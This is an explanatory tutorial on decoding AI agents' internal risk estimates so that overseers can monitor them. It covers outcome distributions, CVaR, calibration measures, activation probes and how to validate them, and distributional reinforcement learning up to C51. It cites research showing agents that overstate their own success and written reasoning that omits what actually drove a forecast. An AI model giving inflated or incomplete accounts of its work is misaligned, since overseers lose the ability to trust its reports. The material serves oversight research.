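# Reading an AI agent's internal risk estimates

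## Risk, outcome distributions and internal estimates

An AI agent may have to choose among actions whose results nobody can predict exactly. A trading program may earn a steady profit for months, then lose it all in one afternoon. A coding assistant with access to a company's servers may fix a fault or delete the database. Before such an agent acts, its overseers would like to know what range of results it internally predicts and how much weight it gives to disaster.

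Most modern agents run on neural networks, and the people who run a network can record every number it computes. Researchers have tried to decode risk estimates from these numbers, and some have compared the decoded estimates with what the agent reports in words. These attempts assume that the agent has an internal estimate of risk, which may not be true.

### Return and value

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. An agent observes a situation, or state, and selects an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy gives the probability that it selects each action in each state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates the scheme with a small grid beside a cliff.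 The agent receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step, 50 for reaching the goal and −100 for walking off the cliff.

The return is the total reward from a given point on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so one starting state can lead to many different returns. The value of a state is the mean return under the agent's policy, and the value of an action is the mean return from taking it and following the policy afterwards. Value therefore depends on how the agent behaves. In Jensen's grid, squares near the cliff have a low value for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls, and a high value for one that reliably walks to the goal.

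An outcome distribution is the set of possible results of an action or situation, each with its probability. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) treats the return as a random variable and the value as the single number obtained by averaging over this distribution. Many agents learn only the value, but distributional reinforcement learning trains agents to predict the whole distribution.

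### Two actions with the same mean

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 9, while action B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.99 and −90 with probability 0.01. B's expected reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, the same as A's, so an agent that compares only expected rewards has no reason to prefer either action.

| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (value) | 9 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 9.95 |
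| Median | 9 | 10 |
| 5% quantile | 9 | 10 |
| Probability of losing 90 or more | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of cases | 9 | −10 |

The standard deviation measures spread around the mean. It separates A from B, but it does not distinguish spread above the mean from spread below it. A gamble that pays 8 with probability 0.99 and 108 with probability 0.01 has exactly B's mean and standard deviation, yet it never results in a loss. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) makes the general criticism that the standard deviation does not focus on the bad cases.

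The 5% quantile of an outcome distribution is the smallest result x for which the probability of getting x or less is at least 5%; the median is the 50% quantile. B has only a 1% probability of −90, so its 5% quantile is 10, which makes B look safer than A. Value-at-risk, a measure used in finance, is a quantile of this kind, and one of the standard objections to it is that it doesn't reflect how bad the results beyond the cut-off are.

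A tail probability is the probability of a result at or beyond some extreme level. For B, the probability of losing 90 or more is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the loss were 9,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the mean result within the worst stated share of cases. The worst 5% of B consists of the 1% of cases that lose 90, plus another 4% that pay 10, so the CVaR is (0.01 × −90 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −10. This calculation counts only some of the cases that pay 10. A common shortcut, the mean of all results at or below the 5% quantile, would include all of B and return 9. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give the corrected definition for distributions like B, where many cases share the same result. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR is the same quantity as what finance calls expected shortfall, and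 that it changes continuously with the chosen share, whereas B's quantile jumps from −90 to 10 as the share passes 1%. CVaR still depends heavily on the chosen share. For B, it is −90 at 1%, −10 at 5%, 0 at 10% and 9 at 100%.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

So far the agent has known the odds of B. Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world, like the 1% here, is called aleatoric, while uncertainty that comes from the agent's lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Suppose an agent thinks B's probability of loss is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. It forecasts a 3% chance of loss on the next play, but it is also uncertain about B's value, which is 9 if the true probability is 1% and 5 if it is 5%. Luis and colleagues distinguish the return distribution, which reflects chance, from the value distribution, which reflects the agent's ignorance. An overseer who decoded only "3%" could not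 tell this agent from one that had played B thousands of times and settled on 3%.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. In Young's construction, every training example comes from a region where the labels are fair coin flips, and the question is about a different region. A single observation from that second region would answer the question, but no number of further examples from the first would help. An agent that always picks A is in much the same position towards B, because more plays of A would teach it nothing about B's odds.

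The terms are ambiguous in other ways too. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as chance in one model but as missing knowledge in a model that includes the coin's physical state. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two opposite ones. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum on one accepted definition, because the hypotheses disagree completely, but close to zero on another, because so few hypotheses remain. A claim to have decoded an agent's epistemic uncertainty therefore means little unless the claimant specifies the definition.

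### Four numbers that an overseer might want

"The risk of B" can refer to at least four different numbers:

- **The true frequency:** how often B really loses. Here it is 1%.
- **The internal estimate:** the probability of loss that the agent's own computation carries, if it carries one.
- **The output spread:** how much the agent's own choices or answers vary when someone runs it repeatedly on the same input.
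- **The stated risk judgement:** the probability or risk level that the agent reports in words or figures.

The true frequency of a loss, the agent's internal estimate, the spread of its outputs and its stated judgement can all differ. Suppose B loses 1% of the time, but the agent played it 200 times in training and never lost, which has about a 13% chance of happening. Its internal estimate of a loss might then be 0.1%, and its learned value for B close to 10. It prefers B and picks it in 80% of runs, but picks A in the other 20% because its policy includes some randomness. When asked about the danger, it answers "about 5%", perhaps because it learned from text in which people speak cautiously about gambles.

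The 80% describes the agent's behaviour and is not a forecast. Even when two of the numbers agree, a third may differ. If this agent had reported its internal estimate of 0.1%, the report would have been honest but too low by a factor of ten. An answer of "1%" would have been correct, but readers could not have used it to infer the estimate behind the agent's choices.

A language model samples its answers from probabilities, so the spread of its outputs is easy to mistake for an estimate of risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how often a fixed query produces a given behaviour across repeated samples. This frequency is a property of the model's outputs, and the model need not represent it anywhere. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the range of answers they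 would give, and found that even reasoning models struggled. Models did better when they first generated many answers and then summarised them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also warn that a model's word-by-word probabilities, its stated confidence and its hedging are not interchangeable, because one can be accurate while another is not.

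### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network processes its input in successive layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and combines them, using weights fixed in training, into a new list. The numbers computed for a given input are called the network's activations. A language model produces a long list of activations at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

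A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some quantity from these activations without changing the large network. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applied linear probes to activations recorded before a model began its answer, to predict whether the answer would succeed. A readout is the number or distribution that an overseer gets from a probe.

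A correct readout does not show that the agent itself has an estimate of the risk. The activations must differ between A and B, or the agent could not choose one over the other. A probe trained on the true odds can therefore learn to output 1% whenever the pattern for B appears, even if no part of the agent computes a chance of loss. In that case, the estimate exists only in the probe. To show that the agent uses an estimate, experimenters need further evidence, such as a change in its choices when they alter the relevant activations.

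### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates of the probability of a bad event, whether an agent states them or a probe reads them out, can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance of going wrong do go wrong. They discriminate well if the cases that go wrong tend to get higher estimates than those that do not.

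Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To compute it, an analyst sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Zero is perfect, though the result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is based on pairs of cases, one where the event happened and one where it did not. It is the share of pairs in which the first case has the higher score, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This explanation adapts one in *What LLM Forecasters Know but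 Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) to risk.

A warning score can rank situations perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose two of ten situations end in disaster, and the score is 0.9 for those two and 0.8 for the other eight. The AUROC is 1 because every disaster scores higher than every safe case. But the observed frequency of disaster is 1 in the 0.9 group and 0 in the 0.8 group, so the scores are off by 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, and the Brier score is 0.514.

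Replacing the score with a constant 0.2 for all ten actions lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.16, but it also lowers AUROC to 0.5. An overseer deciding which of the ten actions to stop would be far better off with the original, badly calibrated score. That score is also easier to repair, because someone with past outcomes can map 0.8 and 0.9 to better probabilities without changing the order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the algebra showing that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the Brier score.

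These measures work poorly for rare events. Always forecasting zero risk for B gives an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.01, while forecasting the correct 1% gives 0 and 0.0099. Both differences look negligible, even though the first forecast misses B's risk entirely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such cases. The rule treats errors of the same proportion roughly alike across several orders of magnitude, and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

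### The case for looking inside

Testing is the obvious alternative to decoding. It works for common failures but can miss rare ones, because tests include far fewer trials than deployment. In 100 trials of B, there is a 37% chance of seeing no loss. If an event has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 trials will almost certainly not produce it, but a billion uses will produce about 1,000 cases. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in deployment. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that for a sufficiently rare event, an estimate from direct sampling will almost certainly be zero. An internal estimate would be available for each decision, before any disaster had occurred. However, an agent that never met the disaster in training may have no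 estimate of it to read, as with the 200 lucky plays of B.

Asking the agent takes even less work, but the answers have been poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model inspect each finished change and estimate the probability that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but its true success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates barely separated correct changes from incorrect ones. Recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates against the outcomes reduced its ECE to 0.01, but this kind of rescaling cannot improve how the estimates rank the changes. These failures were frequent, so an agent has far more examples to learn from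 than it does for one-in-a-million disasters.

Stated reasoning can also be incomplete. Sarfati and colleagues found that removing an influential source from a forecasting model's prompt often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. Developers publish little that would help an overseer judge how far to trust such statements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent model reports and found that none included calibration results.

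Finding out whether the internal number can do better requires experiments that answer several separate questions. Do trained agents represent the spread and tails of the outcome distribution, or only its mean? Does the answer change when agents are trained only to act well? Can a probe recover the chance of a rare loss accurately enough to be useful, and does the agent's behaviour depend on what the probe detects? When the readout and the agent's stated judgement differ, which should an overseer believe?

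## How a probe for risk is trained and tested

Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot that carries boxes along a raised platform and sometimes falls off. Its overseers want a readout of the chance that it will fall in the next ten seconds. They record the network's activations in many situations, label each recording, and fit a probe to predict the labels. They then test the probe on recordings not used to fit it. Several choices in this process affect what the readout means, and even an accurate probe may reveal nothing about any estimate the robot itself makes.

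### Recording activations

Researchers often fit probes to several of the network's layers and keep the probe that does best on validation data, recordings set aside for such choices.

Anyone training a probe on a language model must also choose the token position at which to read the activations. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to an exam question was correct, reading the activations just after the question or just after the finished answer. For the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, AUROC was 0.56 before the answer and 0.74 after it. The later position gave the higher AUROC in all nine of their comparisons between ordinary probes. An overseer who wants to stop an irreversible action can use only the earlier, weaker signal.

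A long plan has activations at hundreds of tokens, and the probe has to combine them into one score. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four methods: averaging over all tokens, using only the last token, taking the highest average score in any 16-token window, and using a learned weight for each token. One dangerous command barely changes the average over the whole plan, but it can dominate the average over a short window.

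The evidence on learned weights is mixed. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), learning which tokens and layers to select raised the F1 score for detecting toxic chat messages from 73.5 to 84.5 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and 100 is perfect). But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found learned weights consistently worse than a plain average in its diagnostic runs. Examples of disasters are usually rare, and the paper warns that when examples of one class are rare, training does little to make the weights favor the tokens that matter.

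### From activations to a probability

Let h be the pooled list of activations, with entries h₁ to hₙ. A linear probe with a logistic output computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The score z can take any value, and the second formula converts it into a probability: z = 0 gives 50%, z = −1 gives 27% and z = −5 gives 0.7%. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. A change in the activations alters the readout unless it is at right angles to this direction.

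Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead. It can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the computation itself, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

### Three kinds of label

The easiest label to collect is the actual outcome, recorded as 1 if the robot fell within ten seconds and 0 if it did not. Each label records only one random outcome, so learning a small probability takes many recordings. For example, action B from the previous section loses 90 with probability 1%, so a thousand plays produce only about ten losses.

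If a simulator can return to the same state, researchers can instead run the agent forward from that state many times and use the share of runs that end badly as the label. With 1,000 runs, the label for B has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The same runs provide returns for estimating quantiles and CVaR. Any faults in the simulator affect these labels, and the labels apply only to the policy the agent followed in it.

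The third source of labels is the agent's own answers. Researchers can ask the agent for the chance of a fall and use its reply as the label, or sample many answers and measure how much they vary. Hager and colleagues describe a method by Kossen and colleagues that takes the second approach, labeling each question by how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

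These labels can lead to very different readouts. Take the agent from the previous section that played B 200 times without a loss. Its internal estimate of a loss was 0.1%, it said "about 5%" when asked, and the true figure was 1%. A probe fitted to enough realised outcomes or simulated continuations would learn to output 1% for B, and one fitted to the agent's statements would learn to output 5%. Neither would output the 0.1% behind the agent's choices. The first would give the true risk, which the agent never worked out, and the second would only reproduce the agent's statements, so it couldn't be used to check them.

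Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) stress that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs, not of the world, so experimenters have to measure it indirectly. Some measures are based on the input, such as how widely a cloud of dots is scattered. Others are based on behaviour, such as a confidence rating or an animal's decision to decline a bet. It is unclear which kind is closer to the brain's own uncertainty, because people may have limited insight into it and other processes may also affect their behaviour.

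Walker and colleagues find studies more convincing when researchers first locate activity that follows the input-based measure and then check whether it also predicts behaviour. An overseer could test a probe fitted to simulated falls in the same way, by looking at cases where its readout is wrong. If the robot slows down when the readout is too high and speeds up when it is too low, the probe probably measures something that the robot uses.

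### Matching the loss to the target

Fitting a probe means choosing the weights that give the lowest average loss, where the loss is a penalty calculated from each forecast and the actual result. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a loss consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if forecasting the feature's true value gives the lowest expected loss. The loss is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well.

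A worse forecast can score better if the error measure doesn't match the quantity being forecast. In a simulation by Gneiting, one forecaster knew the process behind a volatile asset price and always forecast its true mean, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because expected absolute error is minimized by forecasting the median, not the mean. Expected squared error is minimized by forecasting the mean, and on that measure the informed forecaster did better, averaging 5.07 against 7.61.

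| Target | Suitable loss |
|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Log loss or Brier loss |
| Mean return | Squared error |
| Quantile | Pinball loss, which weights misses above and below the forecast unequally |
| Expectile (a mean that weights results above and below it unequally) | Squared error with unequal weights |
| Variance | None of its own; possible together with the mean |
| CVaR | None of its own; possible together with the quantile |

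For a forecast probability p, the log loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The Brier loss is the Brier score of a single forecast. Both are lowest on average at the true probability, but log loss penalizes errors about rare events more strongly. If B's true chance of loss is 1% and a probe puts it at 0.1%, the expected log loss is 25% above its minimum, while the expected Brier loss is less than 1% above its minimum. However, one disaster with a forecast near zero adds a very large log loss, so a few wrong labels can distort the whole fit.

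### Why CVaR needs its quantile

Gneiting proved that no loss is strictly consistent for CVaR, except on severely restricted classes of distributions. Two gambles show why. B has a CVaR of −10 at the 5% level, and so does C, an action that always gives −10. If a strictly consistent loss existed, −10 would be the best forecast for both.

Now suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between B and C. Any forecast's expected loss on this mixture is the average of its expected losses on B and C, so −10 would still be the best forecast. But the mixture gives −90 with probability 0.5%, −10 with probability 50% and 10 with probability 49.5%. Its worst 5% consists of the 0.5% of cases that lose 90 and another 4.5% that lose 10. The CVaR is therefore (0.005 × −90 + 0.045 × −10) / 0.05 = −18, so the supposed loss would give the wrong answer.

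This is difficult because CVaR averages only the worst cases, and which results count as the worst depends on the rest of the distribution. Some of the cases that pay 10 are among the worst 5% for B, but none are among the worst 5% for the mixture. A loss compares a forecast with one result at a time, and a CVaR forecast alone does not include the cut-off for the worst cases.

The quantile supplies this cut-off. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the quantile and CVaR together do have strictly consistent losses, provided the quantile is unique. For a forecast quantile q, a forecast CVaR c, a result y and a tail share α, one member of their family is

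L = eᶜ (c − m − 1), where m = q − max(q − y, 0) / α

The average of m over the results is highest when q is the true quantile, and that highest average is the CVaR. For B, the average is 10 − (0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = −10 when q = 10, and −10.8 when q = 9. A higher m lowers the loss, so fitting moves q towards the true quantile. For a given q, the best c is the average of m, so c moves towards the CVaR.

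Fissler and Ziegel also show that no strictly consistent loss for the pair can be split into one part for the quantile and another for CVaR. A probe fitted this way therefore has two outputs that are trained together. There is still no settled choice among the possible losses in practice, and the one above needs rescaled returns because eᶜ grows quickly.

Researchers can also simulate continuations from each state, calculate the state's CVaR from those runs, and fit the probe to these labels with squared error. Each state needs many runs, because with only 20, the worst 5% is a single run, and the average label for B would be about −8 instead of −10.

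### Held-out data and saturated data

After fitting the probe, researchers measure its calibration and discrimination on a test set. They have to put each of the agent's runs entirely in either the training set or the test set. Two moments a tenth of a second apart in a run have almost the same activations and usually the same outcome. If they are split between the sets, a probe that has only memorised its training examples will look accurate.

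A careful split cannot help if the training data contain no failures. Hager and colleagues studied this problem with three language models and 1,000 easy questions. Each model answered more than 90% of them correctly, perhaps because the questions are simple or because the model memorised them in training. A probe trained on these questions therefore gets hardly any examples of an uncertain model. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 25% of the questions correctly. The probe that read its activations before the answer had an ECE of 0.73, so it must have predicted success almost every time.

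To address this, the researchers made the model artificially uncertain. One version used dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero. Another, called unlearning, trained the model to do worse on the easy questions. The researchers fitted probes to the impaired models and applied those probes to the original ones. The dropout probe had a better Brier score than the ordinary probe in 11 of 12 combinations of model, test and reading position, and the unlearning probe did in 10. In the Llama example, dropout reduced the probe's ECE from 0.73 to 0.28 and its Brier score from 0.72 to 0.27.

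Most of the gain was in calibration. AUROC fell in half of the dropout comparisons, and in the Llama example it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. A constant forecast of 25% would have had a better Brier score in that example, about 0.19, though nobody would have known in advance to choose 25%. Probes trained on uncertainty from ambiguous or unanswerable questions did not help, which suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is a poor substitute for epistemic uncertainty here.

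The same problem arises when a robot never falls during recording. Every label is 0, so the probe learns to output a number close to 0 in every situation. Engineers could impair the robot until it falls, but these results give little reason to expect the probe would then rank dangerous situations much better.

### Criteria for an agent's own estimate

Walker and colleagues collect four criteria that neuroscientists use for claims that brain activity represents something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief. The two sets overlap, and both apply to risk:

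| Walker and colleagues | Herrmann and Levinstein | Requirement for a risk readout |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Accuracy | It follows the risk, at least where the agent could have learned it |
| Specificity | None | It still follows the risk when related features stay fixed |
| Invariance | Uniformity | It works in the same way across situations and subjects |
| None | Coherence | Its probabilities fit together |
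| Functionality | Use | The agent's behaviour depends on it |

All of these are matters of degree. A held-out test checks only the first row.

### A probe that reads distance

Suppose the robot probe does well on held-out runs. The engineers then compare its score with the robot's position and find that z = −d/10, where d is the distance to the edge in centimetres. The network encodes distance because the robot needs it for steering. The robot may follow a simple rule, such as turning whenever it comes within 20 cm of the edge, without computing a probability. If so, only the probe converts distance into a chance of falling.

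**Control tasks.** A probe with enough freedom can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the network computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag, kept the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

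Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe on the second layer was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method, arguing that the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on a control task and would have ranked as the least selective, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

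For a better control, the robot's engineers can group the recordings by distance and shuffle the fall labels within each group. This keeps the suspected shortcut, the link between distance and falls, and removes any other link between the recordings and the labels. A probe that reads only distance will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control on probes that predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so position alone could have produced good scores. Shuffling labels within each position lowered AUROC by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, which shows that the probes had detected more than position.

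A network computes its activations from its input, so the input alone may be enough to make the same forecast. For example, the word "delete" in a language model's prompt may predict trouble. To test this, researchers can train a separate baseline model on the raw input, such as the prompt text or a robot's camera images, using the same labels as the probe. If the baseline is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network has computed the risk. The network may still estimate the risk internally, even when it is obvious from the input.

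**Matched pairs.** Walker and colleagues give the example of a person judging the tilt of a striped pattern. Lower contrast makes the person less certain, so brain activity that tracks uncertainty will also track contrast. To separate the two, experimenters keep contrast fixed and change the uncertainty in some other way. The engineers can likewise keep distance fixed by placing the robot 10 cm from the edge, first on a dry floor and then on a wet one. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 5% on the dry floor and 49% on the wet one, and the distance probe outputs 27% both times. On an equal mix of dry and wet floors, the probe would be perfectly calibrated at this distance, but it would miss the difference in risk between them.

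Pairs should also match on value, because danger usually lowers the expected return, so a readout of value can look like a readout of danger. Actions A and B meet this requirement because they have the same mean but different tails. An experiment in mice, described later, used cues with equal mean rewards for the same reason.

A probe can pass the matched-pair test by computing the risk itself rather than reading an estimate the robot has already formed. The activations might encode distance and wetness separately, and a linear probe trained on both dry and wet floors can add them up. The engineers should therefore train the probe only on dry floors and then test it on wet ones. If the robot combines distance and grip into one estimate of danger, the direction learned on dry floors should respond to water too. If it keeps them separate, nothing in training would have led the probe to give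 wetness any weight.

Probes often fail on data that differs from their training data. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to separate true statements from false ones. The original data contained no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained partly on other negations.

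**Intervention.** Experimenters can also change the activations along the probe's direction and watch what the agent does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adding the weights of one type of probe to the model's activations. If a push towards "danger" makes the agent back away, its behaviour depends on something along that direction. A push of the same size in a random direction should have less effect. If it doesn't, the original push may only have disrupted the network.

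A robot would back away whether the push raised its estimate of risk or shortened its estimate of distance, so a better test is to have it place a box exactly 10 cm from the edge. If the direction encodes distance, the push should make the robot put the box in the wrong place. If it encodes only risk, the robot might slow down or refuse, but any box it places should be in the right spot.

**Coherence.** Separately fitted readouts should agree with the rules of probability. The chance of a fall within five seconds cannot exceed the chance within ten, and the CVaR cannot be higher than the quantile at the same level. Two descriptions of the same situation should also give the same number. Failing these checks is informative, but passing them is weak evidence on its own because the distance probe could pass them all, since a smooth function of distance can be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein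 make the same point about truth, noting that a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

### Separating the agent's estimate from the facts

Most of these tests compare situations that differ in their true risk. Another approach keeps the true risk fixed and changes what the agent has reason to believe about it. Walker and colleagues recommend a similar test for brains, in which experimenters show the same image repeatedly and check whether the decoded uncertainty still predicts behaviour. This works because a brain responds slightly differently each time. Many artificial networks compute identical activations from identical inputs, so experimenters have to create the variation themselves.

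Researchers could train two copies of one agent on different histories of option B, one with no losses in 200 plays and the other with ten. The true chance of a loss is 1% for both. If the probe reads each agent's own estimate, its output should be close to 0 for the first copy and around 5% for the second. The second copy should also choose B less often. A probe that outputs 1% for both has learned the true odds of B rather than either agent's estimate. The comparison requires one probe that is valid for both copies, which is plausible only if their activations remain similar. The dropout and unlearning experiments offer some support for this, since probes fitted to an impaired model remained usable on the original.

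## Agents trained to predict a distribution of outcomes

Designers train some agents to output a distribution of returns, so an overseer needs no probe to read their risk estimates. For each action, the network lists possible returns and their probabilities, which directly show the chance of a large loss. Researchers developed this approach, called distributional reinforcement learning, largely on Atari video games from 2017 onwards. Recent robots use the same methods, and Luis and colleagues also list stratospheric balloons and simulated race cars among the applications.

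### The distributional Bellman equation

The return from taking action a in situation s is

Z(s,a) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = R₀ + γ(R₁ + γR₂ + …)

The bracket is simply the return from the next situation S′ and the next action A′. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which most value-learning agents use:

Q(s,a) = E[R] + γE[Q(S′,A′)]

Here Q is the value of an action and E stands for the mean. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the averaging and work with the whole distribution:

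Z(s,a) = R + γZ(S′,A′), in distribution

"In distribution" means the two sides have the same possible results with the same probabilities. The randomness on the right-hand side comes from the reward, the next situation and action, and the return that follows them.

In the first section's example, action A always returns 9, while action B returns 10 with probability 99% and −90 with probability 1%. Suppose an earlier action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a choice between them, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's policy picks each half the time. We get the earlier action's return distribution by multiplying every later return by 0.9, adding 1, and mixing the results in the policy's proportions. The return is 9.1 with probability 50%, 10 with probability 49.5%, and −80 with probability 0.5%. Its mean is 9.1, which the ordinary equation gives directly as 1 + 0.9 × 9.

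A learning agent doesn't know the later distribution, so it uses its current prediction instead, which is called bootstrapping. Bellemare and colleagues proved that bootstrapping works in principle for a fixed policy. On a suitable measure of distance, each application of the equation reduces the distance between the predictions and the true distributions to at most γ times its previous value.

The guarantee fails when the agent is also improving its policy. The predicted means still converge, but the distributions may not. A and B have the same value, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher value could keep switching between them. The chance of disaster it predicts one step before that choice would then switch between 0 and 1%, while the predicted value stayed the same. Bellemare and colleagues give a similar example, with a tie between a certain reward of 0 and an even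 chance of 1 or −1.

### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues started from the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that outputs one value for each action. They replaced each value with 51 probabilities, one for each of 51 returns spaced evenly from −10 to 10. The resulting agent, C51, learns from one step of experience as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in situation s, then observes the reward r and the next situation s′.
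2. An older copy of the network predicts a distribution for each action in s′, and the algorithm picks the action with the highest mean.
3. The algorithm replaces each of that action's 51 returns z with r + γz. It moves any result outside the range to the nearer end.
4. The new returns rarely coincide with the 51 fixed points, so the algorithm splits each probability between the two nearest points, giving more to the closer one.
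5. Training adjusts the network so that its prediction for a in s moves towards this target. The loss is cross-entropy, which extends log loss to more than two outcomes.

If the episode ends after one play of B, the target is just the reward. Step 3 turns −90 into −10, so a perfectly trained network gives B a 1% chance of −10 and a 99% chance of 10. The probability of a loss is right, but its size is wrong. B's mean also rises from 9 to 9.8, so the agent would prefer B to A. A wider range would fix this, but to choose one, designers must know roughly how bad the results can get. Bellemare and colleagues chose theirs from preliminary experiments on five games.

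Step 4 causes a different error. A's guaranteed return of 9 lies halfway between the points 8.8 and 9.2, so C51 gives each a probability of 50%. The mean is correct, but the standard deviation is 0.2 instead of zero. Bootstrapping repeats the splitting at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the added spread can reach a standard deviation of about 1.4, even when the return is certain. Bellemare and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Atari games. Many of the learned distributions looked like bell curves even though the simulator is deterministic, and the researchers attributed this to the discretisation.

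Some of the predictions reflected real features of the games. In one *Space Invaders* position, three of the actions fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game, and the network predicted a substantial probability that these actions would lead to no more points. In *Pong*, the timing of a reward depends on memory that the agent cannot observe, and the prediction had two peaks. An overseer should therefore take "chance" in these outputs to include anything the agent's inputs leave undetermined, even hidden facts about a deterministic machine.

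C51's median score across 57 games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN. Apart from occasional random moves, it still chose actions by their mean predicted return, so it didn't use the information about risk that its output contained.

### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

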